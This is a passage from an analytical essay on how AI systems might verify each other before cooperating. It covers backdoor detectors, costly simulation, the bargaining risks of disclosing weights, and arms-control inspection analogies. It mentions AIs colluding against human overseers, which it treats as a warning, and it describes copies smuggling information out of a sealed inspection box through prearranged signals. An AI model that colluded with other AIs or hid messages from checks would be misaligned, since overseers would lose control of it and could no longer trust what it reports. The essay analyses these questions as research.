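### Acting on an uncertain belief

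*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this point. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, leaving aside outcomes in which players choose programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. The paper's example is black-box testing, where an inspector sees only the answers to a set of test questions and cannot tell if its counterpart behaves differently on everything else.

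The theorem helps to sort the six properties by whether they can support cooperation. Descent from a particular model can't do so by itself, because a counterpart fine-tuned to cheat is still a descendant of that model. The presence of a mechanism can't either, if another mechanism can override it. Identity with a well-studied checkpoint can support cooperation, as can a bound that covers the inputs in the deal, because a counterpart couldn't become treacherous without losing the property.

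To model cases between complete ignorance and complete knowledge, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief, a list of probabilities for the programs it might be facing. Each program also has a level of caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if its belief implies at least an 80% chance that the opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for one that identifies the opponent.

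They tried eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. They calculated the equilibria at each level of transparency and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common.

Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 when the signals were about the programs' code. With a caution of 1, full cooperation required full transparency.

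The exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to real AIs, because they depend on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about an unsolved mathematical question concerning the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but not through a single threshold. A program that acts on a belief also loses FairBot's main protection, since a misleading signal can lead it to cooperate with a defector. Still, players in the model can cooperate without certainty if they are willing to take some risk. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning, because in their main example the cooperating AIs are colluding against human overseers.

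### Paying to simulate the other side

An inspector may have to pay for what it learns. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could hire an AI from a company called Bobble to invest it. An honest AI would make a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble would split. But Bobble could tell the AI to steal all $150,000, so Alice keeps her money in the bank.

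Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to simulate it for $7,000. The AI can't tell whether it is being simulated. In the new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly.

- Alice saves $100,000 by simulating an AI that would have robbed her. With a 7% chance of robbery, that is worth $7,000 on average, exactly what the simulation costs. If Bobble cheated less, she would stop simulating.
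- Bobble makes $25,000 by being honest. If it cheats, it gets $150,000 one time in six and nothing otherwise, which also averages $25,000. If Alice simulated less often, it would always cheat.

Alice now makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, so both are better off. But some cheating remains even though the simulation is perfect, because Alice wouldn't pay for simulations if Bobble never cheated. If the price of a simulation falls to $1,000, Bobble cheats only 1% of the time, while Alice simulates as often as before. The old outcome, in which Bobble plans to cheat and Alice walks away, also remains possible.

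Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in a broad class of trust games like this one. But when one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation helps only the player who simulates, and when cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private, it can leave both worse off.

### How sure the inspector has to be

An inspector's caution should depend on the stakes. Suppose a deal pays the inspector 3 if the counterpart is honest and −100 if it is treacherous, while making no deal pays 1. If $p$ is the probability that the counterpart is honest, the inspector should accept only if

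$$3p - 100(1 - p) > 1$$

This requires $p$ to be greater than 101/103, or about 98.1%.

Suppose the inspector starts with even odds that its counterpart is honest. Its detector catches 94% of treacherous counterparts and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, the rates that Kabra and colleagues reported for the backdoors their reader detected best. Out of 100 honest counterparts, 80 pass the test, and out of 100 treacherous ones, 6 pass. A counterpart that passes is honest with probability 80/86, or 93%. The deal's average payoff would then be −4.2, so the inspector should still refuse. Since the inspector would refuse whatever the result, the test has no value to it.

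A second test could change the decision. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 64 of the 100 honest counterparts pass both tests, along with an average of 0.36 of the treacherous ones. Passing both raises the probability of honesty to 99.4%, which is high enough to accept the counterpart, but the inspector turns away the other 36 honest ones.

Similar detectors are unlikely to make independent errors. If two detectors look for the same traces in the weights, both will miss a backdoor that doesn't leave them. Suppose the second detector passes 90% of the honest counterparts that passed the first, and half of the treacherous ones. That leaves 72 honest and 3 treacherous counterparts, so one that passes both tests has only a 96% chance of being honest. With the same 90% pass rate for honest counterparts, the second detector would have to catch more than 76% of the treacherous ones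 that the first missed. An inspector should therefore choose a second test that works differently, such as simulating the counterpart in tempting situations or examining its training records.

The probability that a counterpart is honest before any testing matters as much as the tests. If nine counterparts in ten were honest, one that passed the first detector once would have a 99.2% chance of being honest. But nobody knows how common treachery is among capable AIs, and an inspector that overestimated the share of honest counterparts would accept deals it should refuse.

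The inspector can also change the deal. If the worst loss were 25 instead of 100, it would need to be only 92.9% sure, and a single pass would just be enough. A deal that both sides can carry out in stages achieves something similar without reducing the total gain. Compared with no deal, an honest counterpart is worth 2 to the inspector, and a treacherous one costs it 101. Suppose they split the deal into $n$ equal stages, and the inspector stops at the first betrayal. The worst case is a betrayal in the first stage, which costs $101/n$, so the inspector should accept if

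$$p > \frac{101}{101 + 2n}$$

| Stages | Cost of a betrayal in the first stage | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 98.1% |
| 4 | 25.3 | 92.7% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 83.5% |
| 51 | 2.0 | 49.8% |

If the deal is split into four stages, one pass on the detector is enough. With 51 stages, the inspector can accept at even odds without inspecting anything. Splitting the deal works only if the inspector notices a betrayal before the next stage begins and no stage is much bigger than the rest, since a patient traitor would wait for the biggest stage. If the two AIs can't divide the deal, they could limit the loss by placing the stakes in escrow or building an enforcer together, as long as both can trust whatever holds the stakes.

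## What an AI risks by showing its weights

An inspector that misreads another AI's goals may trust an AI that will betray it. The AI that shows its weights also takes a risk, even if the inspector reads its goals correctly, because the inspector can use its copy of the weights for any purpose.

### Four kinds of loss

When one AI (A) discloses its weights to another (B), the most obvious loss is A's lead in ability. B can run a copy of A, fine-tune it for its own purposes, and extract facts that training stored in the weights, including any that A wanted to keep private. A also depends on B's security, because someone could steal the weights from B.

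With a copy of A's weights, B can also search in private, for as long as it likes, for inputs that make A fail. A may learn of a weakness only when B uses it. If B could only query A, it would have to send many strange queries, and A might notice and stop answering. A could retrain to remove a weakness, but its new weights would need a new inspection.

Third, B can use the copy to rehearse. It can try a thousand ways of opening a negotiation, resetting the copy after each one, and then use the most successful on A. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that being able to simulate another player can reduce welfare by making new threats possible. Suppose B gains 20 from a threat if A gives in and loses 30 if A doesn't. If B thinks both equally likely, the threat is worth −5 on average, so B doesn't make it. After rehearsing, B can pick out the threats that work and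 make only those. An AI that never gives in to threats would be safer here, since B would learn from the copy that threatening it is pointless.

Finally, B can learn the worst terms A would accept without understanding the weights, by running a copy of A and making it offers. If the two are dividing 100 units, B can offer the copy 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven offers are enough to find A's limit to the nearest unit, provided the copy answers consistently and has the same information as A. If A's limit depends on a rival offer stored in its memory, B can't find that limit from the weights alone.

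A can't undo any of these losses. B might promise to delete the file, but A can't check whether B kept another copy. Some of what B gains becomes less useful over time, though.

| What B gains | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|
| A's abilities | Until B has better ones of its own |
| Facts stored in the weights | Until they go out of date, which some never do |
| Inputs that make A fail | Until A retrains, or longer if retraining misses the cause |
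| Practice at negotiating with A | Until A's way of negotiating changes |
| A's limit in one deal | Until A's alternatives change |

### What a known limit costs

Suppose A and B can divide 100 units if they agree on how. Without a deal, A can get 20 elsewhere and B can get 30, so a deal gains them 50 in total. An even split of that gain gives A 45 and B 55.

Now suppose B alone learns that A's limit is 20, and B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B offers 21, which A accepts because it is above 20, and B keeps 79. Because of the disclosure, A gets 24 units less than it would have from an even split.

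Disclosure could still be worthwhile for A if the talks would otherwise fail. Let $f$ be the chance that they fail without disclosure, and suppose that successful talks lead to the even split. A then expects

$$20f + 45(1 - f) = 45 - 25f$$

With one-sided disclosure, A gets 21 for certain. This is the better choice only if $45 - 25f$ is below 21, so $f$ must be above 96%. A should therefore keep its limit private unless the talks are almost certain to fail.

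Mutual disclosure can change this, but only if B doesn't control the offer. If B makes the only offer, A still gets 21, even though it knows that B's limit is 30. If a coin toss decides who makes the offer, A gets either 21 or 69, an average of 45, and B gets either 79 or 31, an average of 55. The talks no longer fail, so both do better than they would in secret talks with any chance of failure. But B has no reason to accept the coin toss once it has read A's weights, so they have to agree on it before exchanging weights. They also have to exchange weights simultaneously, or B could read A's and then refuse to send its own.

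A could instead train itself to reject anything below 45. B would then find that the copy turns down 21 every time, so disclosure would protect A. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that commitments conditional on what others do can support precise promises or threats. But B can make itself stubborn too. If A rejects anything below 60 and B rejects anything below 55, they can't reach a deal, even though each can see exactly why.

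### Private information as a cause of conflict

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off settling. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight a war for all of it, with an even chance of winning. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split satisfies both.

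The states could correct their estimates by comparing what they know, but Fearon argues that they often don't because each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide its capabilities because revealing them would make it vulnerable to attack. Words alone can't solve the problem, since each state knows the other will say whatever minimizes the demands made on it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

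Weights are better evidence than a warning, at least if A can prove that it runs them. But preventing a breakdown may not benefit A much. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that A's limit is 20 and a 30% chance that it is 40. If B offers 41, A accepts either way and B keeps 59. If B offers 21, A accepts when its limit is 20, and B keeps 79. When the limit is 40, A refuses and B falls back on 30. B's average from offering 21 is 64.3, so it makes that offer, and the talks fail 30% of the time.

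If A's limit really is 40, A could save the deal by proving it. B would then offer 41, which leaves A 1 unit better off and B 29 units better off. In Fearon's model, too, the states avoid war when nothing is secret, but the state making the demand pushes the other to its limit. A would therefore take all the security risks of disclosure mainly for B's benefit.

Secrets don't always lead to conflict either. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so the outcome of any particular dispute depends partly on chance.

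### When silence counts as bad news

A might want to disclose nothing, but B can draw conclusions from a refusal. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with an example about boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and can stay silent but can't lie. If a box is labeled "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Sellers therefore do best to disclose everything.

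Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year. Among AIs, unravelling would mean that trustworthy ones disclose their weights to stand out, and everyone treats the rest as untrustworthy. The argument holds only if disclosure is free and easy to check, the buyer knows that the seller has the information, and a seller with good news wants buyers to know it. The last condition may not hold in bargaining.

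If B instead thinks A's limit is equally likely to be 20 or 40, offering 41 gives B 59 and offering 21 gives it only 54.5 on average, so B offers 41. An A with a limit of 20 benefits from B's ignorance. But if A is able to prove its limit, B may expect any A with a limit of 40 to do so. B then takes silence to mean a limit of 20 and offers 21, so A gets 20 units less just because it was able to disclose its limit. B might also keep offering 41, since that is another equilibrium of the same game. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) similarly finds, in a more general model, that a party able to disclose evidence does worse in some equilibria than it would without that ability.

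Unravelling can also fail when proving a strength means revealing a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so at even odds it attacks neither. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thought a strong army unlikely, it offers less than a strong country 2 will accept, and they fight.

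An AI's weights reveal its weaknesses as well as its good intentions, so refusing to disclose them is weak evidence of treachery. Suppose that all of 100 treacherous AIs refuse, and that 60 of 100 honest ones also refuse because they are protecting their secrets. An AI that refuses then has a 37.5% chance of being honest, which is well above zero but far below the 98.1% that the undivided deal in the previous section required.

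### Monitoring that reassures and exposes

The same problem explains much of the history of arms control, according to the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state could secretly build weapons and another monitors it. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring catches a violation. It must be high enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum, $\underline{\tau}$. But closer monitoring also reveals more that would help an attacker. Beyond some maximum, $\overline{\tau}$, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. When the two sides can't manage without inspections, they can reach a deal only if

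$$\underline{\tau} \leq \overline{\tau}$$

If inspections need an 80% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but anything above 60% is unsafe for the monitored state, no level of inspection can both deter cheating and keep that state safe. If inspections revealed only violations, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq before the 2003 war shows how badly this can go. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office guarded him, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect Saddam, not to hide weapons. Like Grossman's buyers, high-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had banned weapons. It had none, although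 it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could count them, so no country had to admit inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, and Britain feared that these would reveal how small its stocks of war material were. An AI that wants to reassure a rival could similarly start with things the rival can check for itself, such as a long record of kept agreements.

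Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst when a state keeps its other secrets in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit. Weights are an extreme case, because whatever goals an AI has are spread through the same numbers as its skills, knowledge and weaknesses. Better tools for reading weights may not ease the conflict. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier, since it can also improve espionage. A tool that finds A's goals more reliably could also help B find A's weak points.

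### Disclosing only to those who have committed

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that, before revealing anything, each player submit a program that determines what the player will disclose and how it will act, depending on the programs the others submit.

1. Country 2's program reveals its strength and its weak point only to a program that will offer the agreed split and leave the weak point alone.
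2. Country 1's program does both of these things, provided that country 2's program discloses.
3. If either country submits a different program, the other discloses nothing to it and punishes it.

They prove that players with such programs can reach any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their secrets to it. This includes every outcome that meets this minimum and in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

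Requiring particular programs is as fragile as Tennenholtz's exact-copy test, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that simulates the others and usually discloses only if they would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever. To prevent this, each discloses without checking with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The programs can't tell whether they are in a simulation, because otherwise they could behave well there and cheat in the real game. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain at most

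$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $u$ is 100, this comes to about 2 units. The formula limits the cheat's gain but not the victim's loss, and an AI might reasonably refuse even a small risk of giving its weights to a cheat.

A more basic difficulty, which DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge, is that a program others can read may reveal its secrets before it has decided whether to disclose them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says that requiring agents to reveal strategies or source code may be impractical, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that such schemes work poorly when nobody can fully inspect the code or its owner can change it afterwards.

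One remedy is to keep the strategy separate from the secrets. For a language model, this could mean disclosing the weights but not the memory that holds its alternatives and plans. B could then give its copy of A various invented memories and see how it would act with each. This hides A's current limit, but B still gets A's abilities and weaknesses, so A needs a way to show less than its weights.

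### Revealing only a verdict

During the second round of negotiations over the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory. According to Coe and Vaynman, the sensor showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both sides knew the system could miss some violations, but it was enough for them to reach a deal.

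Cryptography might let an AI prove that its weights pass an agreed test without showing them to anyone. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how someone can commit to a hidden rule, then give a zero-knowledge proof that an announced outcome follows from it. An AI could similarly commit to its weights, then prove that they pass the test.

B then has to trust the test. A zero-knowledge proof can show that A's weights passed, but not that passing means A is honest. If A knows the test in advance, it can train itself to pass. B could keep the test secret until A has committed to its weights, but A should then check what the test measures before running it, because seven yes-or-no results on whether A would accept a given offer would reveal the limit of what it would accept as surely as making seven offers to a copy of A.

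B also needs to know how many tests A took. Suppose a test passes 6% of treacherous AIs. If a treacherous A can secretly take 20 independent tests of this kind and publish its best result, it has a 71% chance of passing at least one. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a party that publicly commits to one test but may privately run more and reveal only some of the results. The party can't get the full benefit of the public test if it could gain by being selective and the other side is unsure enough how many more tests the party can run. A and B would therefore have to agree on a complete list of tests and publish every result.

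### Inspection inside a sealed box

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code there and report only their decisions and the information each side agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This lets B use every method of inspection without keeping A's weights.

Both sides have to trust the box, including the hardware it runs on and the procedure that deletes the copies. B's copy could also hide information in its reports. For example, B and its copy could have agreed in advance that "reject" means A's limit is below 30. A single yes-or-no report can carry only one bit, so A can limit the leak by allowing few reports and fixing when they leave the box. B has to rely on a verdict whose reasons it can't see. This is easier if the inspector in the box is B's own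 copy, as long as A can't tamper with it there.

A neutral inspector could replace the box. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state is complying. In practice, each side may fear that the inspector favours the other, or that the other has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. A third AI inspecting A and B would also know both sides' secrets, which would make it a valuable target.

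### Sending a separate negotiator

The small negotiating programs that a commenter on Hotz's debate proposed would avoid exposing the AIs' weights, since only the result leaves the closed arena where the programs meet. But the result can still give away A's limit. Suppose both negotiators report their side's limit, and the arena splits the gain evenly. If $a$ and $b$ are the reported limits, A receives

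$$a + \frac{100 - a - b}{2} = 50 + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

If A's limit is 20 and B's is 30, A gets 45. B knows its own limit and the rule, so it can work out from the 45 that A's limit is 20. This doesn't hurt A in the current deal, which is already settled, but B can use that knowledge the next time they negotiate.

A can prevent this by giving its negotiator a false limit, which also gets A a better deal. If A's negotiator reports 40, A receives 55. B has the same incentive, and if A reports 60 while B reports 50, the arena has nothing to divide and the talks fail. The negotiators can be honest with each other and still have false instructions. This is Fearon's problem again, because neither side can check the other's limit without looking at the AI behind the negotiator.

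A negotiator also can't guarantee that its AI will honour the result. If the deal is a direct exchange, the AIs could place what they owe in escrow before the negotiators meet, and the arena could release it according to the verdict. They would then need to trust the escrow but not each other's goals. But an AI can't put its future conduct in escrow, so this doesn't work for promises such as not attacking a weaker partner.
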